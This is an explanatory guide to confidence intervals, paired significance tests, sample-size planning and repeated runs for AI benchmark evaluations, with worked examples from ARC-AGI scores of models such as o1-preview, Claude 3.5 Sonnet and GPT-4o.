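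With 30 tasks, the Wald and Wilson limits are only about one point apart at a score of 50%, but the lower limits are seven points apart at 29 of 30. With 400 tasks, the limits agree to within one point at every possible score. Below a few hundred tasks, then, the Wald interval is tolerable for middling scores but misleading for very high or very low ones. The Wilson interval works in both cases and takes no more effort, so there is little reason to use the Wald interval for a proportion.

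The choice between Wald and Wilson intervals matters for the best current models. GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on the 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, which gives a Wald interval of 96.1% to 100.9% and a Wilson interval of 93.8% to 99.7%. The Wilson interval is, if anything, slightly too wide, because the score includes partial credit, and fractional results vary less than all-or-nothing results with the same average.

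For scores that are mostly fractions, such as those on the ARC-AGI-3 games, the standard error should come from the observed spread. With *sᵢ* for the score on one game and *m* for the mean of the *n* scores, it is

*standard error = √(Σ(sᵢ − m)² / (n(n − 1)))*

Arawjo recommends computing the interval for fractional scores on the log-odds (logit) scale and converting it back, which keeps the limits between 0 and 1. In his simulations of such scores, this method covered the true mean 95.1% of the time, compared with 91.4% for an ordinary t interval.

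### When the question is the score on a fixed benchmark

The intervals so far describe ability. A researcher who wants only to predict the model's score on the full benchmark faces less uncertainty, because the tasks already run are part of that score. If the subset is a random draw of *n* tasks from a benchmark of *N*, the standard error shrinks by the finite-population correction:

*corrected standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) × √((N − n) / (N − 1))*

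With 30 of 100 tasks, the correction is √(70 / 99), or 0.84. If a model solves 15 of the 30, its score then has a standard error of 7.7 points instead of 9.1. The corrected Wilson interval uses *n*(*N* − 1) / (*N* − *n*), which is 42.4 here, in place of *n*, and the score times that number in place of *x*. The resulting interval is 36% to 64% for the score on the full benchmark, compared with 33% to 67% for ability.

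The finite population correction reduces the standard error by only 16% when a researcher runs 30% of a large benchmark's tasks, and by 29% when they run half. If they run every task, the corrected standard error is zero, but the standard error for the model's ability is still 5 percentage points if it solves 50 of 100 tasks.

Predicting the score on a different set, such as the semi-private tasks when the researcher has run public ones, adds an error that neither calculation includes. Even if the two sets are equally hard, the second is also a random draw. For *n* tasks run and *M* tasks in the other set, the standard error of the prediction is √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n* + 1/*M*)). If a model solves 15 of 30 tasks and the other set has 120, the standard error is 10.2 percentage points.

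The US standards agency, NIST, distinguishes the same two targets in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of its 2026 report on the subject. It calls the score on the fixed benchmark "benchmark accuracy" and ability "generalized accuracy". The usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a claim that one model is better should specify which is meant.

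*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that always solves half the tasks in a benchmark and never solves the other half. The model scores exactly 50% on every full run, but the usual formula still gives that score the largest possible standard error. That standard error is appropriate if the tasks represent a larger set, but it overstates the variation between runs on the same tasks, which is zero. Most models fall between this case and one where every answer is a coin toss, and measuring how much their answers vary requires repeated runs.

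Ye treats the fixed benchmark as the right target for auditing a published test or comparing two models on the same problems, and the wider population of problems as the right target when the benchmark represents a kind of task. Claims about abstraction or reasoning are about a kind of task, so their error bars should not use the finite-population correction, even if the researcher has run most of the benchmark.

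### Tasks that share a concept or have several test inputs

The standard formula also assumes that the results are independent. Two test inputs of one ARC task share a rule, so a model that finds the rule will usually get both right. Results on tasks built around the same concept may also be correlated. Statisticians call groups of related results clusters, and ignoring them makes the standard error too small.

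For clusters of equal size, the loss of information depends on the number of items per cluster, *b*, and on the correlation between results in the same cluster, *ρ*:

*design effect = 1 + ρ(b − 1)*

*effective sample size = n / design effect*

ConceptARC has 160 tasks with three test inputs each, or 480 inputs in total. If a model's results on inputs from the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2, and the 480 inputs carry as much information as 240 independent ones. If the model always gets all three inputs in a task right or all three wrong, the 480 inputs carry only as much information as 160 independent ones.

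Researchers who have the individual results can calculate the clustered standard error directly. In a compact form of Miller's formula, they subtract the overall score from each result, add up these deviations within each cluster, square each cluster's total and sum the squares over all clusters:

*clustered standard error = √(Σ(cluster total)²) / n*

Suppose a model is tested on ten tasks with three test inputs each. It gets all three inputs right on four tasks, two on one task, one on another and none on the remaining four, which makes 15 of 30. The average is 1.5 correct inputs per task. Eight tasks differ from that average by 1.5 and two differ by 0.5. The squares of these differences add up to 18.5, so the clustered standard error is √18.5 / 30, or 14.3 percentage points. The ordinary formula, which treats the inputs as independent, gives 9.1 points. The 30 inputs therefore give about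 as much precision as 12 independent ones.

Replacing 30 with 12.2 in the Wilson formula widens the interval from 33%–67% to 26%–74%. When there are few clusters, the correlation is poorly known, so Anglin recommends also multiplying the effective sample size by (1.96 / *t*)², where *t* is the corresponding value of the t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. For ten clusters, *t* is 2.26 and the interval widens to 23%–77%.

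The size of the problem varies between benchmarks. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three tests with related questions. The clustered errors were 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, a reading test, and 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages. They were 3 times as large on DROP, another reading test, which has about 16 questions per passage. Most ARC-AGI tasks have only one or two test inputs, so the effect is smaller. The 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks have 167 inputs in total. If a model always solves either all of a task's inputs or none of them, treating every input as independent understates the standard error by a factor of about 1.2. Scoring each task once, as solved or not solved, avoids the problem.

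Which interval to trust is less clear when there are few clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that neither the ordinary nor the clustered Wald interval had correct coverage on small sets, and that only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate did. Anglin later found that the Wilson interval with both adjustments had close to 95% coverage with 5 to 50 clusters. However, the correlation within clusters was only about 0.1 in Anglin's simulation, while the distributions in Bowyer and colleagues' simulation imply an average of about 0.6. Test inputs that share an ARC rule are probably closer to the higher correlation, where there is less evidence that the adjusted Wilson interval is accurate.

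Clustering by concept matters when a researcher tests a few concepts and draws a conclusion about abstraction in general. Suppose the subset has six tasks from each of five ConceptARC concepts, the model solves 15 of the 30, and the correlation between results within a concept is 0.1. The design effect is 1.5, which reduces the effective number of tasks from 30 to 20. Adjusting for having only five clusters reduces it further, to 10, and the interval runs from 24% to 76%. If the conclusion concerns only those five concepts, neither adjustment is needed, because the differences between concepts are not sampling error.

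## Comparing two models on the same tasks

Suppose models A and B attempt the same 30 tasks. A solves 18 (60%) and B solves 12 (40%). The Wilson intervals for the two scores, 42% to 75% and 25% to 58%, overlap heavily, but this does not settle whether A is better. Each interval allows for the chance that the sample contains unusually easy or hard tasks, and both models attempted the same sample. A paired comparison, which compares the results task by task, removes much of this shared variation from the difference.

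### Which tasks carry information

Each task has one of four outcomes. In the example, they might be distributed like this:

| | B solves it | B fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solves it | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| A fails it | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 12 | 18 | 30 |

Both models solved ten tasks and both failed another ten. These 20 tasks add equally to the two scores, so they give no reason to prefer either model. All the evidence about which is better comes from the ten discordant tasks, which one model solved and the other did not. A won eight of them and B won two. With *b* for the tasks only A solved, *c* for those only B solved and *n* for all tasks, the difference between the scores is

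*difference = (b − c) / n*

or 20 percentage points here. The tasks on which the models agree still affect the size of the gap. If A won eight tasks and lost two out of 300, the evidence that A is better would be just as strong, but the gap would be only two points.

Scores of 60% and 40% could also come from other tables. If A had solved every task B solved, the split would be six to none. If the two had solved no task in common, it would be 18 to 12. The first split is much stronger evidence that A is better.

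### The exact sign test

If two models are equally good, a discordant task is as likely to go to one as to the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact sign test, also called the exact McNemar test, asks how often fair tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. With *m* = *b* + *c* discordant tasks and *c* as the smaller count, the two-sided p-value is

*p = 2 × (C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, c)) / 2ᵐ*

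where *C(m, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks out of *m*. The factor of two allows for an equally uneven split in the other direction. For eight tasks won and two lost, the sum is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56, and *p* is 2 × 56 / 1,024, or 0.11. By the usual threshold of 0.05, a 20-point lead on 30 tasks is not significant.

The most lopsided result is that one model wins every discordant task. The sum is then 1, so *p* = 2 / 2ᵐ. Five wins and no losses give 0.0625, and six wins give 0.031. A model therefore has to win at least six tasks before any result can be significant, however many tasks the two models attempted. Every loss raises the requirement:

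| Tasks lost | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins needed | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 23 |
| p-value | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.041 | 0.035 |

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a worked example that falls exactly on this limit. A repair method corrects eight of 20 answers and spoils one, which raises the score from 40% to 75%, with a p-value of 0.039. With one fewer correction, the gain would still have been 30 points, but the p-value would have been 0.07.

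Large gaps on small sets of tasks are often not statistically significant. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) compares Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini on questions whose context the researchers varied. On German questions with incomplete context, GPT-4o-mini led by 14.3 points, but the p-value was 0.39. Both figures would be consistent with a set of 28 questions on which GPT-4o-mini did better on eight and worse on four.

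### Exact, mid-p and approximate versions

The exact test raises false alarms less often than its threshold allows, because the number of wins is a whole number, so the p-value moves in jumps and rarely lands close to 0.05. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated the false-alarm rate for 9,595 combinations of sample size, success rate and agreement. With 10 to 30 pairs, the exact test's rate averaged 0.9%, compared with the 5% permitted. The average is low partly because the combinations include many success rates near 0% and 100%, where discordant pairs are scarce.

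They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value:

*mid-p = p − C(m, c) / 2ᵐ*

The mid-p value always equals the exact p-value for one more win, so every requirement in the table above falls by one win, and five wins without a loss are enough. For the eight-to-two split, mid-p is 0.065. The mid-p test isn't guaranteed to keep its false-alarm rate below 5%, but it did so in all 9,595 cases.

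A third version uses the normal approximation and divides *b* − *c* by √(*b* + *c*). Under this version, four wins and no losses count as significant (*p* = 0.046), although four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. Fagerland and colleagues found that its overall false-alarm rate exceeded 5% in 29% of cases but never reached 5.4%. For a few dozen tasks, mid-p is a sensible default, and the exact test suits a researcher who wants a guarantee that the false-alarm rate won't exceed 5%. The researcher has to choose before seeing the results, because a split of seven to one is significant under mid-p but not under the exact test.

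### o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o in 2024

The sign test requires knowing which tasks each model solved. ARC Prize publishes individual task scores only for the public tasks, so nobody outside the foundation has this information for the semi-private sets. For the public tasks, AIMS's *ARC-AGI* page collects the released answers of 80 systems on 526 items from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which lets anyone count the tasks that one model solved and the other did not.

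Two total scores can still limit the range of possible p-values. If the models solve *x* and *y* of *n* tasks, the number they both solve lies between *x* + *y* − *n* (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *x* and *y*. Each possible overlap determines how many tasks each model solved alone, and those two counts give a p-value.

In September 2024, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, on the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. It scored 18%, while two general models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored 14% and 5%.

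| Comparison | Scores | Split and p-value with the most overlap | Split and p-value with no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and GPT-4o | 18, 5 | 13 to 0, *p* = 0.0002 | 18 to 5, *p* = 0.011 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o | 14, 5 | 9 to 0, *p* = 0.004 | 14 to 5, *p* = 0.064 |
| o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18, 14 | 4 to 0, *p* = 0.125 | 18 to 14, *p* = 0.60 |

o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o is significant no matter how many tasks both models solved. Its lead over Claude is not significant under any overlap, because a difference of four tasks cannot produce six wins without a loss. Whether Claude's lead over GPT-4o is significant depends on the overlap, but a single task solved by both would bring the p-value down to 0.049. Models tend to solve the same easy tasks, so that lead is probably significant too.

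These counts are approximate because the scores include partial credit. Two other models in the test, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5, scored 9.5% and 4.5%, which require half points on 100 tasks. A whole-number score may also contain pairs of half points. The result against GPT-4o is robust to this uncertainty. Even if o1-preview had fully solved only 15 tasks and earned its other three points from half points, the p-value would be at most 0.041. The comparison with Claude is slightly less secure. It could reach significance if two of Claude's 14 points came from half points and none of o1-preview's did, but only if o1-preview had also solved every task that Claude solved.

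The results on the 400 public tasks don't support the idea that o1-preview was ahead of Claude. It scored 21.2% and Claude scored 21%, a difference of about one task. When the counts differ by one, the exact p-value is 1 no matter how many tasks both models solved. GPT-4o was far behind on the public tasks too, at 9%.

The evidence in September 2024 showed that OpenAI's reasoning model was better at these puzzles than OpenAI's general model, but not that reasoning models were better than general models, since one general model scored about the same as o1-preview. Stronger evidence came within months. *ARC-AGI-2* lists o3 at medium effort at 53% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, compared with 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The p-value for that difference is below 0.0001, however many tasks both models solved.

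### The same scores on 30 tasks

With only 30 of the 100 semi-private tasks, the researcher would expect o1-preview to solve about five, Claude about four and GPT-4o one or two. If o1-preview solved five and GPT-4o one, the strongest possible split would be four to none, and the p-value of 0.125 would be too high to show the clear difference in the table above.

A lucky draw of 30 tasks could still have shown a significant difference. Suppose o1-preview solved everything GPT-4o solved, plus 13 more of the 100 tasks. A random subset of 30 would contain four of those 13 on average, and would contain the six or more needed for significance only about 15% of the time. In the other 85% of draws, a researcher would have reported no significant difference, even though one model scored more than three times as high as the other on the full set.

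Comparisons of current models have the same problem at the other end of the scale. *PotARCin* (2026), a test of several skills related to each ARC rule, finds that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus at low effort get 89% and 88% of output grids right on the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. Two models with those scores can disagree on at most 23% of tasks, or seven out of 30. If they tend to fail the same tasks, they typically disagree on closer to three, which is too few for any split between the models to be statistically significant.

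### Standard errors with and without pairing

The sign test shows whether a difference is distinguishable from zero. To show how large it might be, researchers need a standard error for the difference. If each model attempted its own tasks, Miller's unpaired formula applies:

*unpaired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)*

Here *SE_A* and *SE_B* are the standard errors of the two scores. For scores of 18 and 12 out of 30, each standard error is 8.9 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference is 12.6 points.

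When both models attempted the same tasks, each task contributes +1 if only A solved it, −1 if only B did and 0 otherwise. The variance of these values is the paired variance, *V*:

*V = (b + c) / n − ((b − c) / n)²*

*paired standard error = √(V / n)*

In the example, *V* is 0.333 − 0.04, or 0.293, and the paired standard error is 9.9 points. Miller also gives a form that needs only the two standard errors and the correlation *r* between the models' results:

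*paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)*

The correlation in the example is 0.39. Pairing reduces the variance of the difference whenever *r* is positive, which means the models tend to do badly on the same tasks. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it requires no extra runs. He suggests publishing the difference, its standard error and the correlation along with the scores.

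The two models' scores limit the possible correlation for the same reason that they limit the overlap. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives formulas for these limits. For scores of 18% and 5%, the correlation must lie between −0.11 and 0.49, so it is a mistake to assume a value such as 0.7, which is impossible for this pair.

On small sets of tasks, the standard error can make a difference look more certain than it is. A 95% interval of 1.96 paired standard errors on either side of the 20-point lead runs from 0.6 to 39.4 points. This excludes zero, yet the lead is not significant in either the exact test (p = 0.11) or the mid-p test (p = 0.065). In simulations of paired results on 3 to 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that the true difference fell outside such intervals much more often than it should have. With a few dozen tasks, it is safer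 to judge significance with a sign test and use this interval as a rough guide to the size of the difference.

### How many tasks a difference requires

A researcher can calculate before a run which differences it is likely to detect. The measured gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. If the true gap were exactly that large, the measured gap would fall short half the time. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, which makes 2.8 in total. Setting the true gap *δ* equal to 2.8√(*V* / *n*) and solving for *n* gives Miller's sample-size formula for one answer per task:

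*n = 7.85 × V / δ²*

*minimum detectable difference = 2.8 × √(V / n)*

The table uses a paired variance of 0.25, which is typical when two models score near 50%. The last column covers the case where each model attempts a different set of tasks.

| Tasks | Same tasks for both models (*V* = 0.25) | Different tasks for each model (*V* at most 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26 points | up to 36 points |
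| 50 | 20 points | up to 28 points |
| 100 | 14 points | up to 20 points |
| 120 | 13 points | up to 18 points |
| 400 | 7 points | up to 10 points |

Detecting a ten-point gap takes 196 shared tasks, more than the 120 in the public ARC-AGI-2 set. If two models have true scores of 60% and 70%, testing both on the same 40 tasks raises the power from about 15% to about 24%, which is still poor.

No ARC benchmark has enough tasks to detect a small gap between two models. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference requires 969 questions. That figure assumes fractional scores with no run-to-run variation and a paired variance of 1/9. If tasks are scored only as solved or failed and the paired variance is 0.25, the same gap requires about 2,180 questions.

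The formula is optimistic for small sets because it relies on the normal approximation. With 30 tasks and a true gap of 26 points, the exact test detects the gap only about 66% of the time, and the mid-p test about 77%. Fagerland and colleagues also found that the mid-p test needed fewer pairs to reach 80% power for a 25-point gap. Averaged over a range of success rates and levels of agreement, it needed 43 pairs and the exact test needed 49. They warn against planning a study with these averages, since the number of pairs needed depends heavily on how often the paired results agree.

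When the two scores are similar, a calculator for unpaired tests can also give the number of tasks needed, if its number of tasks per model is multiplied by 1 − *r* to account for the pairing. For true scores of 65% and 60% and a correlation *r* of 0.3, the calculator gives about 1,470 tasks, and the adjustment reduces this to about 1,030. Kotawala gets 1,028 from the paired variance. If the calculator's formula counts the variance of only one model, this method gives 515 tasks, about half the number needed.

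### How large the paired variance usually is

Before a run, nobody knows how many tasks will be discordant. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. The paired variance is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is one model's score, so the standard error of the difference between two models is usually about the same as that of a single score.

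The difference between two independent results would have a variance of 2*p*(1 − *p*), so Wang's rule implies that sharing tasks halves the variance, to 0.25 for scores near 50%, 0.16 at 80% and 0.09 at 90%.

Wang explains the pattern by supposing that each task has its own probability *u* of being solved, the same for both models, and that each model's answer is a separate draw. The variance of the difference between their scores on a task is then 2*u*(1 − *u*). If *u* follows a Beta(*p*, 1 − *p*) distribution across tasks, so that most tasks are either nearly always solved or nearly always failed, this variance averages exactly *p*(1 − *p*). On this account, two similar models differ mainly because their answers vary by chance, not because they are good at different tasks.

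Kotawala's data provide a partial check of Wang's rule. Across 40 comparisons between five open models with seven or eight billion parameters, an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one, close to the factor of two that the rule implies. Kotawala presents this as a gain over Miller's formula, but that formula already accounts for pairing, so the gain is over an unpaired test. The rule fits less well among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. Correlations between models next to each other in that ranking ranged from 0.45 to 0.99, while the rule implies 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, the true paired variance is only a fifth of what the rule gives.

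Wang's plots do not show whether the rule holds when two models differ greatly, because Wang left out pairs more than five standard errors apart. For such pairs the rule sometimes cannot hold, because a gap of *δ* requires a paired variance of at least *δ*(1 − *δ*), the value when the weaker model solves no task that the stronger one fails. For scores of 90% and 50%, the minimum is 0.24. The rule gives 0.25 if *p* is the lower score, just above the minimum, but an impossible 0.09 if *p* is the higher one. For o1-preview and GPT-4o, the minimum is 0.113, and the rule gives 0.148 from o1-preview's score but an impossible 0.048 from GPT-4o's.

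Using the score closer to 50% is therefore safer. The problem matters little for very large gaps, which are usually significant whether or not the variance is right. In Kotawala's 40 comparisons, every gap above five points passed the test for adequate size, and every gap of two points or less failed it.

A comparison between a reasoning model and a general model may break the rule in another way. Wang attributes the regularity to similarity between models, which developers train on similar data with similar methods. A long reasoning phase could let a model solve tasks that a general model never solves, while the general model still solves some that the reasoning model gets wrong by overthinking. The correlation would then be lower and the paired variance higher. Wang's main examples are programming and mathematics tests, so they do not show whether this happens on grid puzzles. A researcher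 with task-level results does not need the rule, because they can count the discordant tasks.

### Why harder tasks do not replace more tasks

ARC grids are almost impossible to guess, so a few very hard tasks might provide as much evidence as many easy ones. Wang accepts this argument in one situation, when a model solves an important open problem. Success was so improbable beforehand that a single case is strong evidence of an ability.

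That reasoning supports a claim that a model can do something at all, but it helps little with a claim that one model is better than another. On tasks hard enough for one success to be remarkable, both models will usually fail, and a task that both fail gives no information about which is better. Once both models solve some of the tasks, the coin-toss argument still applies. Wang imagines a mixed system that picks A's or B's answer at random for each task. Its score varies with the picks, even though neither model ever guesses. Five wins and no losses therefore give a p-value of 0.0625 however hard the benchmark is.

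The early scores on ARC-AGI-2 are an example. *ARC-AGI-2* reports that the best models in May 2025 scored 3.0% on the semi-private set, which is fewer than four of the 120 tasks. No model could have beaten another by six tasks, so the benchmark could not rank them. The paper treats scores below 5% as mostly noise. Wang suggests that anyone who builds smaller, harder tests should also get more information from each question, for example by examining how the model reached its answer as well as whether it was right.

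### The probability that one model is better

People usually want to know the probability that A is better than B. A Bayesian calculation gives this probability once the researcher has chosen a prior, but a p-value does not. Bowyer and colleagues describe a method that needs only the two scores. The researcher draws many values from the Beta posterior for A's ability and as many from the posterior for B's, then counts how often A's value is higher. For scores of 18 and 12 out of 30, the probability that A is better is about 94%.

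This ignores the pairing. Bowyer and colleagues also provide a paired method, based on a statistical model of correlated results, which was the most accurate approach in their simulations on small sets. There is a simpler calculation for anyone who has the table of four outcomes. If every combination of shares for the four outcomes is equally likely beforehand, the share of discordant tasks that A would win in the long run has a Beta(*b* + 1, *c* + 1) distribution. A is better if that share is above one half, so

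*probability that A is better = probability that Beta(b + 1, c + 1) exceeds 0.5*

For the split of eight to two, the Bayesian probability that A is better is 97%. When A is ahead, this probability always equals 1 minus half the mid-p value, so it contains the same information as the mid-p test. The two can still leave very different impressions, since "97% likely to be better" sounds much firmer than "not significant, *p* = 0.065".

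The 97% is the probability that A is better by any amount, however small. The probability that A leads by at least ten points is a little under 80%. The 97% also depends on the prior, which treats large differences as quite plausible. That may be reasonable for a reasoning model and a general model from different companies. Large differences are less likely between two versions of the same model, and a prior that reflected this would bring the 97% closer to 50%.

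For o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the semi-private tasks, the unpaired method gives a probability just under 80% that o1-preview was better. The paired formula gives a probability from 76%, if there is no overlap, to 97%, if overlap is at its maximum. This is moderate evidence in o1-preview's favour, but it leaves out the near-tie on the public tasks.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

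A non-significant result is most often misread as showing that the two models are equally good. The unpaired 95% interval for o1-preview's lead over Claude runs from −6 to 14 points, so the data were compatible with a substantial lead as well as a small deficit. *PriorProof* (2026) reports a similar result from another field, comparing an automatic measure of how novel a proof's technique is with the judgements of language models. On 76 items, the best language model won 15 and lost eight (p = 0.21). The measured gap was nine points, with an interval of about −3 to 21.

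Showing that two models are about equal takes more tasks than most subsets contain. The researcher has to name the largest gap that would not matter and show that the whole interval lies within it. For a margin of five points and a paired variance of 0.25, that requires at least 385 tasks, even if the two models get identical scores.

The 0.05 threshold for significance is arbitrary. Kotawala compared Gemma 7B with Llama 3 8B on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with 10,042 questions, and found a gap of 0.46 points. The p-value was 0.049 with the normal approximation and 0.054 with the exact test, although the evidence was the same. Reporting the counts of wins and losses lets readers see how close the result is.

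It is also a mistake to rank two models by whether each one's lead over a third is significant. Suppose that in 2024 neither o1-preview nor Claude had solved any task that GPT-4o solved. The lead of o1-preview over GPT-4o would then have been significant (*p* = 0.011) and Claude's would not (*p* = 0.064). This would not show that o1-preview was better than Claude, because the direct comparison between them gives a p-value of at least 0.125.

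## Repeated runs and how to divide a fixed budget

A researcher who has tested two models on 30 tasks and has money left can rerun those tasks or add new ones. Rerunning helps because a model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. But it reduces only the error in a score that comes from this variation, while adding tasks also reduces the error that comes from using a small sample of tasks.

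### The two parts of the variance

Let *u* again be the probability that a model solves a particular task on one run. Two quantities then describe the model on a benchmark:

- *τ²* is the variance of *u* across tasks, which causes task-sampling error.
- *σ²* is the average of *u*(1 − *u*) over tasks, which causes run-to-run variation.

If the researcher runs each of *n* tasks *K* times and averages the results, then

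*variance of the score = (τ² + σ²/K) / n*

With one run per task, *τ²* + *σ²* equals *p*(1 − *p*), the variance used to calculate the standard error of a single score. That standard error therefore already includes run-to-run variation, so adding a separate margin for it would count that variation twice.

In Miller's example, the values of *u* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so *τ²* is 1/12 and *σ²* is 1/6. The last column applies these values to 30 tasks.

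| Runs per task | Reduction in variance | Standard error on 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 9.1 points |
| 2 | one third | 7.5 points |
| 4 | one half | 6.5 points |
| 6 | five ninths | 6.1 points |
| Unlimited | two thirds | 5.3 points |

Running 60 tasks once also gives a standard error of 6.5 points, with half as many calls as running 30 tasks four times.

Repeated answers to one task form a cluster, like test inputs that share a rule, so the standard error should be calculated from the *n* task averages. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. When they treated a model's 495 results as independent, the interval for its ability was typically about half as wide as it should have been.

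### Repeats when two models share the tasks

For a comparison, Miller uses three quantities. *ω²* is the variance across tasks of the difference between the two models' probabilities of solving a task. *σ_A²* and *σ_B²* are the run-to-run variances of models A and B. If A runs each task *K_A* times and B runs it *K_B* times, then

*minimum detectable difference = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n)*

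Miller sets *ω²* to 1/9 and both run-to-run variances to 1/6. On 30 tasks, going from one run to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from about 34 points to 19, and no number of runs brings it below 17. Ten runs take 300 calls per model, and using those calls to run 300 different tasks once each would lower the minimum to 11 points.

The 34 points exceed the 26 given earlier for 30 shared tasks because Miller's values add up to a paired variance of 0.44, not 0.25. In the example, Miller also mistakenly derives 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' probabilities. That correlation gives 1/12, which would lower the minimum detectable difference from 33 points to 17.

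Pairing cancels the task-sampling error that two models share, but it doesn't remove each model's run-to-run variation. Suppose *τ²* is 0.19 and *σ²* is 0.06 for both models, and their probabilities correlate at 0.9. Run-to-run variation makes up 24% of the variance of each score. In the difference between their scores, *ω²* is only 0.038 and the two run-to-run variances add up to 0.12, or 76% of the total. Repeated runs can therefore make a comparison of similar models much more precise even when they add little precision to each model's score.

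### Measurements on mathematics and programming tests

Wang compared pairs of models and measured how much of the standard error of their difference came from task sampling and how much from run-to-run variation. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, each model answered every problem about 1,000 times. The standard error from task sampling was typically less than half that from run-to-run variation, so averaging enough runs would cut the total standard error of the difference by more than half.

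Wang considers two typical models that score around 50% on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. Without pairing or repeated runs, their scores must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over repeated runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

The largest effect was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, where the task-sampling part was about a sixth of the run-to-run part. Averaging 36 runs would reduce the standard error to about a quarter of its single-run value. The two models in that comparison were trained from the same starting point, so they were unusually alike. A reasoning model and a general model are probably less alike, which makes *ω²* larger and repeats less useful.

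In studies of single models, variation between runs made up a smaller share of the variance. In Zhou and colleagues' data, models solved about 80% of problems either on all five runs or on none. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on 128 tasks. The agent solved 10 tasks on every run, 35 on some runs and 83 on none. Variation between runs of the same task accounted for 34% of the variance. These figures are compatible with Wang's, which describe the difference between two models.

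### What ArcMemo's three runs show

Nobody appears to have published the two parts separately for ARC tasks. Some studies report how much total scores vary. For example, *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports the standard deviation and range of scores across ten repeated runs of Gemini models on the 120 public tasks. One earlier study gives enough detail to calculate both parts.

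In *ARCMEMO*, Ho, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether OpenAI's o4-mini solves more puzzles when it can consult a memory of ideas from earlier ones. They drew 100 of the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 at random and ran each setting three times, because the same prompts had given noticeably different scores. The model wrote a program for each task instead of the answer grid. Under their strict scoring, which requires one program to solve all of a task's test inputs, the model solved 46, 45 and 47 tasks without memory and 49 in each run with it.

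The three identical totals suggest that the model behaved the same way on every run, but it did not. The published scores for one, two and three attempts determine how many tasks it solved on each number of runs:

| Solved on | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| All three runs | 33 tasks | 33 tasks |
| Two runs | 13 tasks | 18 tasks |
| One run | 13 tasks | 12 tasks |
| No run | 41 tasks | 37 tasks |

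With memory, the results of 30 tasks changed from run to run, and the changes happened to cancel out. These counts give a *σ²* of about 0.087 without memory and 0.10 with it, which are 35% and 40% of the total variance. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval for either score by about a fifth.

A *σ²* of 0.10 on 100 tasks means totals should typically vary by about three tasks, so the reported standard deviation of 0.00 was luck. The same memory setting scored 60.5%, 66% and 58.5% with two rounds of feedback on its programs. The spread of a few totals is a poor measure of run-to-run variation. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions with five runs each, estimates from the individual questions had about 500 times less variance than estimates from the five totals.

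Ho and colleagues present the memory as an improvement. With it, the official two-attempt score rose from 55.2% to 59.3%, and the strict single-run average rose from 46% to 49%. Even with three runs per setting, run-to-run variation alone gives the three-point gain in the single-run average a standard error of 2.5 points. The gain may be real, but these runs do not establish it, even for the 100 tasks tested.

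The run-to-run share of the variance may be smaller for other kinds of solver. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) repeated identical runs of a small model that outputs grids directly and trains briefly on each task. It scored around 30% on the 120 semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.94 points across runs. That gives a *σ²* of about 0.045, roughly a fifth of the total variance.

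They ran too few repeats on the semi-private set to give such a figure for their reasoning models. On the public tasks, however, one reasoning model solved 63 of 172 test inputs in a single attempt and 99 in at least one of 8 to 22 attempts. Its results must therefore have varied between attempts on many inputs, although the attempts may not all have had the same limit on reasoning.

### Why new tasks come before repeats

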